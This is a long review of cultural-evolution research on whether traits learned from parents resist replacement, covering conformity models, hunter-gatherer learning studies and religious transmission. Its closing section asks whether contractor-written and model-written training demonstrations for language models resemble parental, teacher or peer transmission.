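Under conformity, a trait that 60% of people hold rises to about 65%, and one that 10% hold falls to 2.8%. This protects a parental tradition that most of the neighbourhood shares, because a newcomer's alternative starts out rare. It works against a minority family's traditions, because the children see a different majority outside the home. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* also points out that if conformity dominated human learning, small improvements would never spread, however useful they were.

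Learners who copy successful people or the majority have to look beyond their two parents, who are a very small sample. McElreath and Strimling (2008), in *When Natural Selection Favors Imitation of Parents*, expect parents to have less effect on these learners as neighbourhoods grow.

### Traits that help people become teachers

Learning outside the family also changes which traits do well. A trait that passes only from parent to child can spread if its holders have more children. Once children learn from other adults too, a trait can also spread by making its holders more likely to become teachers, leaders or celebrities, even if they have fewer children as a result. *Trust and Cooperation* quotes Richerson and Boyd's remark that some beliefs make people more likely to be imitated because they are more likely to survive or become socially prominent. According to McElreath and Strimling,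 Richerson and Boyd gave science as an example of a vocation that may leave people with fewer children but recruits followers by exposing others to their ideas.

Some arithmetic makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose a rare devotion to study halves the number of children people have but makes them three times as likely to become teachers. For simplicity, each child has one parent and copies either that parent, with probability $v$, or a teacher, with probability $1-v$. If a small share $x$ of adults are devoted to study, they are the parents of about $0.5x$ of the children and make up about $3x$ of the teachers. The share in the next generation is then

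$$x' \approx 0.5\,v\,x + 3(1-v)\,x.$$

If children learn only from parents ($v = 1$), the trait halves in every generation. If they copy parents and teachers equally often, it grows by 75% per generation. It spreads whenever $v$ is below 0.8, so more than a fifth of learning has to come from teachers.

An argument like this could help explain why Italian women copied small families while they were still rare. If women with fewer children were more often in positions where others noticed and admired them, their example would have had an influence out of proportion to their numbers.

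Traits can also spread in this way when they do little for anyone. McElreath and Strimling call a belief "parasitic" if it diverts its holder's energy from raising a family to spreading the belief. They suggest that learning from parents gives partial protection, because a belief that passes from parent to child depends on the parent having children. An infection that passes from mother to child may evolve to be milder for the same reason. The protection lasts only as long as children learn mostly at home.

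### When it pays to copy parents

If copying parents has advantages and disadvantages, natural selection might have given people a stronger tendency to copy them in some matters than in others. McElreath and Strimling modelled this with three inherited strategies. Some people work out the best behaviour for themselves, with some loss of fitness. Others copy a random adult, and the rest copy one of their parents. The environment sometimes changes, making everything people learned before useless.

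When behaviour affects how many children people have, a parent's behaviour is more likely to be good than a random adult's, because adults who behave well have more children. In McElreath and Strimling's example, a couple has four children if both partners behave well, three if only one does, and two if neither does. With one couple of each kind, an average of five and a half of the nine children, or 61%, would learn the good behaviour by copying one of their parents at random. In a large population with the same mix of couples, copying a random adult would work only half the time.

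Copying parents works less well after the environment changes. The first people to discover the new best behaviour are those who work things out for themselves, and children who inherit a tendency to copy are less likely to have such parents. These children can learn the new behaviour sooner by copying other adults.

In the fertility model, the success of copying parents depends on how often the environment changes. If working things out alone reduces a person's fertility by 7%, copying parents can exclude the other strategies in the long run only when the environment changes in fewer than 7% of generations. Copying parents is also favoured when behaviour strongly affects fertility. If behaviour affects children's survival instead, every couple has the same number of children, so being born is no evidence of the quality of one's parents' behaviour. Copying parents then has an advantage only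 if parents are easier to learn from.

McElreath and Strimling predict that mothers should prefer to copy their own mothers when learning to look after children, but not when learning to find food. People should also rely on parents more for knowledge that stays useful, such as how to navigate by the stars, than for knowledge that goes out of date, such as where the fish are this year. If this is right, traits learned from parents would often last because people learn from their parents the kinds of things that don't need to change. Learning from parents would then not fully explain why a trait lasts.

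### Keeping a trait without using it

In McElreath and Strimling's model, each person knows one behaviour at a time, so learning a new one means losing the old. *Memory, innovation and vertical learning* (Ammar, Fogarty and Kandler, 2025) instead simulates 200 individuals who can each remember up to 500 variants, though they use only one at a time. Their environment switches between two states, such as wet and dry, and each variant is useful in only one of them. Individuals are more likely to forget variants they rarely use. If the variant they pick from memory isn't good enough, they copy someone who is doing well or invent something. The paper compares populations whose children start with everything their parent knows to populations whose children start with nothing.

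Starting with a parent's knowledge was a disadvantage when the environment switched every half a generation or faster. Children inherited large collections of variants, many of them mediocre, and often picked one of these instead of the best they had. The disadvantage shrank when individuals were better at choosing. When the environment switched about once a generation or less often, parental learning helped because it preserved knowledge that nobody currently needed. When the old conditions came back, somebody still knew what to do and others could copy them.

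The benefit was largest when the environment changed at an intermediate rate and when useful inventions were rare, as in the version where 95% of inventions were nearly worthless. It was small in very stable environments, because people had forgotten the unused variants before conditions changed again. *Social learning and memory*, an earlier model that this one builds on, found that forgetting rarely used variants leaves people with a small stock of mostly good ones.

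Ammar and colleagues assume that children inherit their parent's whole repertoire without error, an extreme they say they chose to show the strongest effect. Enquist and colleagues consider perfect copying unrealistic, and ordinary errors would erase some of the stored knowledge. But even if only one or two people in the model remember a variant from their parents, copying between unrelated people can spread it again when it becomes useful.

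Memory also makes it harder to tell whether one trait has replaced another. Suppose Ana takes up the quick method because she is busy, but remembers how to leave dough overnight. A survey of what people bake would count her as having switched, but if yeast became scarce she could go back to her father's method, which needs less of it. To find out whether she has kept the trait, someone would have to ask her to bake an overnight loaf.

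### Conditions for parental traits to last

"Traits learned from parents resist replacement" is therefore a claim about a combination of circumstances.

| | Parental traits should last if | They should give way if |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | It is nearly perfect, or children also learn from others who have the trait | Each child depends on one fallible teacher |
| Later learning | There is little of it, or people seldom drop the trait | People often meet alternatives and switch easily |
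| Neighbours | Most share the trait and learners copy the majority | Most have a different trait and learners copy the majority |
| The alternative | It has no visible advantage and no prestigious holders | It is clearly better, or it helps people become teachers |
| The environment | It changes slowly, or old conditions return before people forget | New conditions keep making old knowledge useless |

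Most of these conditions would protect a trait learned from a teacher as well as one learned from a parent. Parents have an additional advantage where they are easier to copy than other adults, where having had children is evidence that their behaviour works, and where they reach the child first. A study that finds a strong resemblance between adults and their parents would need to separate these advantages from how hard the measured traits are to replace.

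## What has been measured in human societies?

In a 1982 paper, Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues measured how much students resemble their parents. They gave biology students at Stanford a survey of 38 questions on religion, politics, entertainment, sport, beliefs and habits. Most were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the student attended church or believed in UFOs. The students asked their parents and two friends, one man and one woman, to fill in the same survey. Both parents replied for 203 students, and both friends replied for 98.

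The researchers then calculated the correlation between the students' answers and those of their parents and friends. At a correlation of 0, a parent's answer doesn't help predict the student's, and at 1 it predicts the student's answer perfectly. The correlation with parents was 0.57 for religion, 0.32 for politics, and lower for entertainment, sport, beliefs and habits, in that order. The correlation with friends ranged from 0.05 to 0.20, and was slightly higher than with parents only for sport and beliefs.

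Feldman gives religion and politics as examples of traits learned from parents, so the results fit the theory. But people can be similar without having learned from each other. Students may choose friends who already agree with them, and parents pass on genes as well as opinions. McElreath and Strimling cite a review which found that, once researchers account for genes, parents and children are little or no more alike in traits such as personality. Parents also tend to resemble other adults in a child's life, whom nobody surveyed. For example, a Catholic student may have learned her faith mostly from a priest and a school that her parents chose.

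Tamariz and colleagues ran an updated survey between 2020 and 2023, with 1,905 students at the University of Western Australia and 4,000 of their parents, grandparents and friends. They dropped questions about UFOs and horoscopes and added some about social media. For the 582 students with replies from at least one parent and one friend, they estimated the influence of parents and friends together, so that a view shared by everyone wouldn't count twice. Students resembled their families most in religiosity, politics, environmentalism and health, and less in music, reading and use of media. Grandparents also had an indirect influence. Although the design separates the influence of parents from that of friends, it can't distinguish the effects of upbringing from those of genes. The sample was also 72% women at a single university, and many students recruited no relatives or friends.

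### Who hunter-gatherers learn from

In 1986 Hewlett and Cavalli-Sforza published a study of the Aka, net hunters in the forests of the Central African Republic. They asked adults, adolescents and children how they had learned 50 skills and kinds of knowledge. Parents and grandparents accounted for 84.5% of the learning. Songs and dances were an exception, as 41% of adults said they had learned particular ones by watching and listening to many people.

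In their 2024 review, Hewlett and colleagues compared this result with later studies and reanalysed several of them, including a survey of 421 adults among the Tsimane', who hunt, gather and farm in Bolivia. Men credited their parents with 45.5% of their skills, and women credited theirs with 53.3%. Counting all relatives raises these shares to about 85% and 90%, which Hewlett and colleagues describe as not very different from the Aka figure. But the Aka figure covers only parents and grandparents, and the comparable Tsimane' shares are 54% for men and 63% for women.

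The figures vary far more when researchers ask a different question or watch children directly. The table gives results that Hewlett and colleagues report.

| People | Evidence | What the figure counts | Parents' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aka of all ages | Interviews about the past | 50 skills and kinds of knowledge | 84.5%, including grandparents |
| Tsimane' adults | Interviews about the past | 81 skills for men, 62 for women | 45.5% for men, 53.3% for women |
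| Aka infants | Observation | Episodes of teaching | 71.4% |
| Aka in middle childhood and adolescence | Observation | All learning from others | 14.1% and 14.4% |
| BaYaka in middle childhood and adolescence | Observation | Episodes of teaching | 10.7% and 4.8% |
| Chabu men | Interviews about the past | How they learned to hunt with spears | 80% mentioned their father |
| Chabu adolescents | Interviews about the present | With whom they prefer to hunt with spears | 14% mentioned their father |

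By adolescence, other people had taken the parents' place, but who they were differed between societies. Adults outside the family accounted for 38% of what Aka adolescents learned. Among the BaYaka of the Republic of Congo, adolescents received 68% of their teaching from unrelated members of their own generation.

Children also do much of their work alone. *Social Networks and Knowledge Transmission Strategies among Baka Children, Southeastern Cameroon* (Gallois, Lubbers and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with 58 children aged 5 to 16 about their hunting, gathering, fishing and farming over the previous 24 hours. The children did 61.7% of these activities alone and 26% with only other children. Parents or grandparents were present in 5.1%. These figures show who could have taught the children that day, but not who they originally learned the skills from. A child visiting a snare by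 herself may be practising something her mother taught her years before.

### Why the methods disagree

Researchers who interview people about the past usually count each skill once, under the person credited with teaching it, while observers count every lesson they see. Suppose Ana's father showed her in a single afternoon how to leave dough overnight, and she then baked with friends every week for five years. Asked at forty who taught her, she would name her father, but an observer who followed her for a day during those five years would have recorded only the friends.

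The methods also cover different ages. Adults can look back to infancy, when parents do most of the teaching, but the observations of older Aka and BaYaka children begin after that. In a comparison of 23 hunter-gatherer groups that Hewlett and colleagues cite, children had acquired 45% of a broad range of skills and knowledge by age six or seven. Hunter-gatherer children often sleep beside their parents until about ten, but observers usually follow each child for four to eight hours during the day, so they miss whatever parents say at night.

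Interviews may overstate parents' influence because people expect parents to teach such things. According to McElreath and Strimling, the anthropologist Robert Aunger, who studied food taboos in the Ituri Forest in central Africa, argued that reports of parental influence often reflect this expectation. They add that Aka adults behave so much alike that observing them probably couldn't show whether the reports were right. If every father and neighbour makes the same net, you can't tell from a son's net which of them he copied.

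The figures for the Chabu of Ethiopia seem to contradict each other most sharply, but they come from different questions. Researchers asked 50 men about the past and 28 adolescents about whom they would like to hunt with. Many adolescents preferred a trusted older friend or a skilled hunter, and could still have learned the basics from a father. The wording may not explain the whole gap, though. When researchers asked 20 BaYaka adolescents who had taught them to hunt with spears and who they would like to learn from, fathers made up 18.5% of answers to the first question and 15.9% of answers to the second. Chabu fathers may also do less of the teaching now than they did when the men were young, and neither set of interviews can rule that out.

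Where the researchers worked also matters. A typical hunter-gatherer camp has 25 to 35 people, so a child has few companions of the same age. The Baka children lived in a settled village of more than 250 people and had many. Researchers also differed in what they counted. Those working with the Aka included religious beliefs and social norms, which adolescents often learn from adults outside the family, while those working with the BaYaka recorded only the teaching of subsistence skills.

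Better questions can reduce bias in interviews. Soldati, Hanazaki and colleagues (2015), in *Does Environmental Instability Favor the Production and Horizontal Transmission of Knowledge*, asked 58 heads of families in south-east Brazil about medicinal plants. They picked five plants at random from those each person knew and asked when, from whom and in what situation the person had learned about each one. Parents, especially mothers, were still the main source, and childhood was the main time for learning.

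This study also tested whether people rely less on their parents when conditions change. One community was long settled, while the other two were recent land-reform settlements where many families had come from cities or from a different kind of landscape. Learning from peers was more common in the less stable communities, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Migrants had also learned about many of their plants before they moved, so their memories of childhood lessons may be poor evidence of how they would learn something new.

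### Who taught a trait and how long it lasted

None of these figures measures persistence, because the share of people who hold a trait can fall quickly even when the correlation between parents and children is high. In two imaginary towns, both spouses are religious in half of the couples and neither is in the other half. In the first town, 78.5% of the children of religious parents are religious, and so are 21.5% of the other children. The correlation between parents and children is 0.57, as in the Stanford survey, and half of the children are religious, the same share as among their parents. In the second town, half of the children of religious parents are religious and none of the other children are. The correlation is almost the same, at 0.58, but the share of religious people falls from 50% to 25% in one generation.

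Britain is more like the second town. Voas and Crockett (2005), in *Religion in Britain*, estimated that parents pass on only about half of their religiosity, while children of non-religious parents nearly always end up non-religious too. If this continued, the share of religious people would halve each generation even if no adult lost their faith. Among the Stanford students, religion was the trait most strongly tied to parents, yet it can change quickly in a population because parents so often fail to pass it on. In the model of Enquist and colleagues, where a skill disappears if too few lessons succeed, religion in Britain would be dying out.

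The failures might happen because parents stop trying to teach religion or children learn it and then drop it. In simulations based on the Australian survey data, Tamariz and colleagues found that outside influences mattered more than parents and friends did for non-religiosity and left-wing views. These influences could include the media, other acquaintances or the person's own reflection. Parents may therefore strongly affect which children are religious, while the wider society largely determines how many are.

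Religion can also grow quickly. *Cultural Transmission and Religion* reviews evidence that communal Quran study and attendance at Islamic schools rose in Indonesia after the financial crisis of 1997–98, and that religiosity rises sharply after natural disasters. These changes are too fast to come from a new generation growing up, so people must have changed their own behavior. Attendance may respond to hardship more easily than belief does, but both results are evidence against the idea that traits taught by families always change slowly.

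Written records can also show a trait rising and falling. Kashima (2014), in *How can you capture cultural dynamics?*, describes a study that counted the names of trees in the dated quotations of the Oxford English Dictionary. Adjusted for the number of quotations in each period, tree names became much more common up to the nineteenth century, then declined sharply in the early twentieth. The count measures changes in what people wrote about, but it doesn't show who taught them to recognise trees.

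A single survey of different age groups is a poor substitute for a record kept over time. If people of twenty are less religious than people of sixty, religion may be declining, or people may become more religious as they age. Kashima describes a similar dispute about narcissism in the United States, where age seems to matter more than generation. To separate the effects of age and generation, researchers have to question people of the same age in different years or follow the same people as they grow older.

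Comparisons between societies cover much longer periods. In *Cultural variation in Africa*, Guglielmino, Viganotti and colleagues (1995) examined which customs African societies have in common. Societies with a shared history tended to have similar family and kinship customs, and the researchers concluded that families had probably passed them down. Hewlett and colleagues cite a comparable study of 172 native North American cultures, in which a culture's history predicted its technology, marriage customs and settlements better than its natural environment did.

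These studies are good evidence that some customs last for a very long time, but weaker evidence that parents preserved them. McElreath and Strimling point out that languages show the same pattern, although children eagerly learn them from people other than their parents. Learning only from parents also doesn't keep groups different when people move between them. Suppose everyone bakes overnight in one village and nobody does in another of equal size. If 5% of each village moves to the other every generation and children copy only their parents, the gap shrinks by a tenth per generation, from 100 percentage points to 35 after ten generations and 12 after twenty. Something else, such as newcomers' children adopting the majority's method, would have to keep the villages different.

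Who teaches a trait can also depend on the kind of trait. In the Tsimane' research, people learned about the market economy from relatives of their own generation, and about oral traditions and disappearing skills from grandparents. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's theory predicts this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show that grandparents make a tradition last, because old people are often the only ones left who can teach a dying skill.

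Aunger's study of food taboos comes closest to testing whether what parents teach survives later learning. His analysis suggests that people in the Ituri Forest first learn their taboos from their parents, and that other adults later greatly change which taboos they hold. Food taboos may be easier to drop than a religion or a language, so the result may not hold for everything parents teach. But it is evidence against the claim that a trait resists replacement simply because parents taught it.

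### What people choose to pass on

People can know two versions of the same thing and teach only one. *Context congruence* describes an experiment in which 64 students each learned two methods for working out which way the last gear in a row of seven connected gears would turn if the first turned clockwise. One method was to count the gears, since the first and last turn the same way when the number is odd. The other was to point to each gear in turn while saying "clockwise, anticlockwise" to the end of the row.

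Students learned one method from the experimenter, whom they knew as an expert, and the other from an actor posing as a fellow participant. The researchers varied which method came from whom and which came first. Each student then had to explain the puzzle to either a novice or another peer. Two students suspected the deception, so the analysis covers the remaining 62.

| Whom the student taught | Passed on the expert's method | Passed on the peer's method |
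|---|---|---|
| A novice | 27 | 3 |
| A peer | 14 | 18 |

The audience clearly mattered, since 90% of students gave novices the expert's method but only 44% gave it to peers. It is less clear that people prefer to share a peer's method with peers, because a split of 18 to 14 could easily be chance. The researchers attribute the results to a tendency to favour the expert and a tendency to repeat what was learned in a similar situation. Both favour the expert's method when the listener is a novice, but they conflict when the listener is a peer.

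This result is the basis for the suggestion that people might teach their children what their own parents taught them, regardless of what they do among friends. The experiment supports this only weakly, because the "expert" was a researcher rather than a parent and the students taught the puzzle minutes after learning it.

### What a population's history can reveal

Researchers who study the distant past can't interview anyone, so they have to use the customs they find to infer how people learned them. Kandler, Wilder and Fortunato (2017), in *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution*, tested how well this could work by simulating populations in which they already knew who copied whom. Each population had 25 to 100 people in five ten-year age groups, and five traits with five equally good variants each.

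Everyone starts with their parent's variant of every trait, apart from occasional copying errors. One trait never changes after that, which makes it purely vertical. In each later decade, people may copy the other traits again, always from someone in their own age group for the horizontal trait and from someone older for the oblique one.

The researchers simulated 30,000 histories and compared the results of each pair of transmission modes. An overlap of 1 means two modes produced the same range of results, and 0 means their results never coincided. The researchers counted two modes as distinguishable if their overlap was below 0.2. The table shows populations of 50 people with frequent copying and many errors.

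| Modes compared | Overlap in the shares of all five variants at one moment | Overlap in how long the leading variant stays ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical and horizontal | 0.63 | 0 |
| Vertical and oblique | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Horizontal and oblique | 0.52 | 0.10 |

Even complete knowledge of a population at one moment couldn't identify the mode of transmission. The population's history was much more informative. The leading variant stayed ahead longest under vertical transmission, as the theory predicts, and longer under oblique than horizontal transmission. Under oblique transmission, an old person's variant can reach everyone younger, so variants common among the oldest people spread to the rest of the population.

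Oblique and vertical transmission were still hard to tell apart. If the most common variant stayed the same for a very long time, that suggested vertical transmission, from parents. If it changed sooner, that suggested oblique transmission, from other older people, but many histories in between could have come from either. When errors and copying were rare, no measure could distinguish any of the modes. Conformity also kept a variant the most common for longer, so a custom may last because newcomers copy the majority.

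These results assume that the researcher knows the leading variant at all times, and archaeologists seldom do. Real people also learn in several ways at once. When the simulated people copied peers and elders equally often, Kandler and colleagues could reliably distinguish the mixture only from purely vertical learning. They recommend using such data to rule out unlikely explanations rather than to identify the correct one. For example, a very quick change in pottery style makes learning from parents alone unlikely, but a style that lasts for centuries could result from learning from parents, learning from other elders, or conformity.

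### Parents teach first and longest

Vertical transmission is slow in the simulation because children learn only once, at birth. It would be just as slow if they copied an unrelated nurse instead.

In human societies, parents usually teach earlier than anyone else and over more years. Hunter-gatherer children learn mostly from their parents until about the age of four, then spend their days in mixed-age groups until about twelve. Adolescents increasingly learn complex skills, such as spear hunting, from other adults. The teacher, the learner's age and the difficulty of the skill therefore all change together. A man might remember how to use a knife better than how to make a canoe because his mother taught him to use the knife, because he was three when he learned, or because he has used a knife every day since.

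There is little laboratory evidence that people favour the method they learn first. In the gear experiment, the order of the lessons had no significant effect when the researchers tested it directly, and in their simulations the bias towards the first method was only 0.037 on a scale that runs to 1. But both lessons took place in the same session, so the experiment doesn't test whether order matters when someone learns one method at age six and the other at thirty.

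A fairer test would compare children who learned the same skill at the same age and practised it equally, some with a parent and some with another adult, and check years later who had kept it. Comparing societies is a partial substitute. Among the Efe of the Democratic Republic of Congo, mothers wean their children earlier than in other hunter-gatherer groups, and many adults have few or no children of their own. Efe children therefore join the mixed-age group sooner and have more adults other than their parents to teach them. If early lessons last regardless of who teaches them, Efe children should retain what they learn from those other adults as well as children elsewhere retain what they learn from their parents at the same age.

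## Are contractor-written demonstrations more like parental, teacher or peer transmission?

We usually know who a human learner's parents, teachers and friends are, even if we don't know which of them taught a particular skill. A language model has no family or school, so we have to decide which people or models count as its parents, teachers and peers before we can use the theory to predict anything. That decision depends on who writes the demonstrations, who chooses the writers and what instructions the writers follow.

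### Who writes the demonstrations

Ouyang and colleagues hired contractors to write the demonstrations for InstructGPT in 2022. They tested applicants on recognising potentially harmful answers and on sensitivity to the preferences of different groups, and hired those who did well. Some of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model. The contractors made up others, including some based on what people on OpenAI's waiting list hoped to use it for. For each prompt, a contractor inferred what the user wanted as best they could and wrote an answer, or skipped the prompt if it was too unclear. If the roughly 40 contractors divided the 13,000 prompts evenly, each wrote about 325 demonstrations.

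The contractors wrote the answers, but OpenAI decided what made an answer good. For example, if a user asked for something harmful, being helpful would conflict with being harmless. OpenAI prioritized helpfulness during training, then asked the contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness when they evaluated the finished models.

Some companies now select specialised groups of annotators, the people who write or rate training answers, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). But models have taken over much of the writing. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, reports that over 98% of the data that leading developers use to shape their models' behaviour is synthetic, meaning model-written, in the cases they have documented. The figure comes from other researchers' work and covers only developers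 who publish such details, so it may not be typical of the industry.

People still influence model-written demonstrations by choosing the prompts, filtering or editing the answers, and writing the rules. For example, in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) studied a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to follow a specification, a document that describes how a model should behave. This one set out a philosophy of impermanence. Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote answers that applied the philosophy to a wide range of prompts, along with the reasoning behind them. Claude did the contractors' job, with the specification as its instructions.

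### Four kinds of demonstrator

A demonstrator can be a human contractor, a predecessor of the learner, an unrelated model or the learner itself.

| Demonstrator | Example | Closest human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Human contractor | The people who wrote answers for InstructGPT | A hired teacher |
| Predecessor model | An assistant whose answers help train the next version | A parent or older relative |
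| Unrelated model | Claude Opus writing answers for Qwen3-32B | A peer or an outside teacher |
| The learner itself | Qwen3-32B answering everyday requests and then training on its answers | Practice |

Language models are often trained on demonstrations from unrelated models because anyone with access to a strong model can collect its answers. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), which traces the origin of reasoning models' tendency to write "wait", lists a model released in July 2025 whose developers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on responses from DeepSeek-R1-0528, a model from a different company.

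A learner that trains on its own answers gets nothing from anyone else, so this is practice rather than cultural transmission. But the distinction can be unclear when the learner rewrites someone else's answers. In one of de la Fuente and Conmy's experiments, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote answers that showed concern for animals, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B rewrote them before training on them. De la Fuente and Conmy call such text on-model because the learner wrote it, but the concern for animals came from GPT-4.1. Similarly, Ana might write up the retired baker's recipe in her own words and learn it from her notes.

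*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang and Anand, 2026) describes on-policy distillation as increasingly common. This method also has two contributors. The learner writes the text, and a teacher model supplies the probability it would have given to each possible next token. Training then moves the learner's probabilities towards the teacher's, as if Ana were kneading the dough while the baker corrected her hands. To classify such cases, we have to ask where the trait came from, as well as who wrote the text.

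### What counts as a generation

*Why Cognitive Science is Needed for a Viable Theoretical Framework* (2018) objects to calling learning from parents "vertical". It argues that parent and child are biological relations, so whether a trait comes from kin or non-kin is irrelevant to cultural evolution, and that separating oblique from vertical transmission makes the same mistake. This is partly right, since kinship has no effect of its own in the equations for the speed of change. The labels are still useful for studying people because we can tell who someone's parents are without knowing what they taught.

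Gilestro calls transmission vertical when information passes from one generation of models to the next, either because developers train a model on an earlier one's output or because they average the weights of existing models. Under this definition, a model trained on a competitor's answers counts as the competitor's descendant. All learning from another model's output would be vertical, so we would have no other kind to compare it with when testing the claim that vertical transmission is slower.

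Other researchers define generations differently. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes a chain in which each model learns from text written by the one before, but every model starts from the same base. Each model is the child of the previous one in terms of what it learns from, but all of them are siblings in terms of their starting weights. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) suggests that a new generation could begin when companies switch to new base models or new ways of prompting, but calls this highly idealised because companies don't all switch at once.

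A definition closer to the human one is that a model belongs to an earlier generation than the learner if the learner's developer intends the learner to replace it. An assistant that helps to train its successor is then an elder, and a rival company's current model is a peer. Release dates alone would be ambiguous. Qwen2.5-7B came out in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 in May 2025, so the demonstrator was younger than the base model it taught but two months older than the resulting model. DeepSeek-R1-0528 and the new model are peers under this definition, since neither was meant to replace the other.

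Human contractors aren't members of the model population, so they belong to an older generation only in the sense that they had the skill before the model did. Gilestro's framework has a different role for human data, which is immigration. If each model learns only from a sample of its predecessor's output, rare traits disappear by chance, as rare surnames do in a small village. Real data from outside can bring them back. In Gilestro's simplest model, when $m$ real examples join a much larger model-written sample in each generation, the variety that survives is about

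$$\frac{2m}{2m+1}$$

of the variety in the real data. One example per generation preserves two-thirds of it and ten preserve about 95%, however much model-written text there is.

Even if people write only 2% of the demonstrations, they could therefore strongly influence variety. But this estimate is an average over all traits, and rare traits need many more examples. A trait that appears in one human answer in 10,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing among 2,000 human answers. The model also treats learning as simple resampling. In the neural networks that Gilestro trained, the benefit of real data appeared more gradually.

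### How researchers have described training

Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues come close to classifying demonstrations in *Machine Culture*. They divide cultural evolution into variation, transmission and selection, and discuss human influence on models mainly as selection, including the creation and curation of training data. They suggest that in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model is like a student who produces many solutions, and people are like teachers who pick the best. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) likewise describes people as shaping how machine behaviour evolves by selecting among AI systems.

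Selection describes ranking well, because people choose between answers the model wrote, but it fits less well when a contractor writes an answer from scratch. Such a demonstration fits Brinkmann and colleagues' own definition of transmission, which includes learning by observation.

*Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) uses a classification from psychology that separates learning by imitation, instruction and collaboration, and counts supervised fine-tuning as imitation. This describes how a model learns but not from whom, since a person can imitate a parent, a teacher or a peer.

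Nobody appears to have classified hand-written demonstrations as vertical, oblique or horizontal transmission, so the comparison below relies on the definitions of the three modes.

| | Parents | Teachers | Peers | Contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older generation? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, loosely |
| Number per learner | Two | One to many | A few to many | Dozens for InstructGPT |
| Who chooses them? | Nobody | Parents, schools or the learner | Mostly the learner | The developer |
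| Can the learner refuse? | Rarely at first | To some extent | Often | No |
| Do they have the trait themselves? | Usually | Usually | Usually | Not necessarily |
| When do they teach? | First | After parents have begun | From early childhood onwards | After pretraining |

Contractors most resemble teachers, because they are outsiders hired to teach a learner that already knows a great deal. But unlike parents, teachers or peers, they teach a learner that can't refuse the lesson, and they needn't have the trait they are teaching.

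Because a language model can't refuse a demonstration, it learns most in supervised fine-tuning from the parts to which it gave the lowest probability. This is almost the opposite of how people tend to resist ideas that don't fit what they already believe, as in Jansson's model. A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If it gives the contractor's next token a probability $p$, training pushes that token's score up in proportion to $1-p$. A token with a probability of 0.98 gets a push of 0.02, while one with a probability of 0.02 gets a push of 0.98, which is 49 times as strong.

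Earlier training still affects what the model learns from the demonstrations. The model may learn a new habit for one kind of request without applying it to others, much as a child may be polite at school and rude at home.

### The developer as parent

The best argument for treating the developer as a parent is that it controls the model's whole upbringing. It chooses the pretraining text, writes the instructions, hires the contractors and decides when training ends. It may use the same instructions for several models, and an earlier model may write demonstrations for the next. Each company's assistants could then share a distinctive manner for years.

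Developers don't usually demonstrate anything themselves. When OpenAI hired contractors, it acted more like a parent choosing a school. The contractors don't reach the learner first either, because a model has already learned from pretraining text by countless people before it sees its first demonstration. Hewlett and colleagues describe something similar in humans, which they call cumulative transmission, where learners pick up skills such as language and cooking through repeated experience with many members of their group. They expect this kind of transmission to conserve culture. If the people who teach first have a lasting advantage, it belongs to those who wrote the pretraining text rather than to the contractors.

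A predecessor model is a better candidate for a parent, but transmission from it needn't be conservative, because developers can choose which of its answers to use. In *Model 6*, parents can at most double a rare trait's share in a generation, even if children of mixed couples always adopt it. Suppose an assistant ends 1% of its answers with a joke, and its developer likes the jokes. The developer could collect 100,000 answers, keep the 1,000 or so that end with a joke and train the successor on them alone. The successor might then end nearly every answer with a joke, up from 1% one generation earlier, even though it has only one parent. Human parents can't filter their behaviour like this before their children see it.

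### The contractor as teacher

Contractors fit the definition of oblique transmission most easily. *Light Will be Thrown* (2016), a review of cultural evolution, gives formal teaching as its example of oblique transmission, and contractors have something like a syllabus and a training course. Hewlett and colleagues use a definition of teaching as changing one's behaviour to help someone else learn, and a contractor does this when she writes a careful answer to a request that nobody sent to her personally.

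A human teacher can see when a pupil hasn't understood and can explain, but contractors writing demonstrations get no response from the model. The early demonstrations usually contained only an answer. Developers can now include an explanation, and de la Fuente and Conmy tested whether this helps. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on worked maths problems with the final answer in a box, then asked it for things like gift advice and technical instructions. It boxed its final answer only 10.3% of the time. When they added a sentence to each training answer stating that the writer always boxes the final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%.

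Models seem to benefit from being told the rule, as pupils do, but some of the improvement has nothing to do with understanding it. A neutral sentence, which said only that the question came from a larger set of problems, also raised the rate, to 62.5%, and De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Other filler sentences gave smaller increases, which suggests that the stated rule does help.

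Comparing contractors to teachers also doesn't settle how fast cultural change will be. Change is fastest when one teacher has many learners and slowest when many teachers teach the same thing to one learner. Which case fits better depends on how the contractors work together.

### Another current model as peer

Two models that compete for the same users are contemporaries, so learning from each other's answers counts as horizontal transmission. *Data Pollination* uses its title as the name for the clearest case, the unintentional circulation of model-written text through online platforms and the huge datasets that developers collect from the web. A phrase that one assistant overuses could reach others this way, much as slang spreads through a school.

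Deliberately copying another model fits peer transmission less well. People choose their own friends, and the friends learn from them in return, whereas a developer chooses the model that its own model will copy, and the copied model usually learns nothing. Developers also tend to choose a stronger model, which makes it more like an expert than a friend. If many developers choose the same one, transmission becomes one-to-many, and that model's habits could spread quickly to models that have never learned from one another. Judged by the models' dates, this would still look like peer learning.

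Models can also influence each other after release. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* points out that one agent can pass information to another in context, meaning through the text the second agent is reading. This influence is more mutual, but it doesn't change the second agent's weights, so the information is lost when the conversation ends unless something stores the text.

### Many contractors, one set of instructions

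Forty contractors teaching one model looks like concerted transmission, where a whole group teaches one learner the same trait. But the contractors follow instructions that a few researchers wrote, so the lesson passes from a few people to many, and then to one model.

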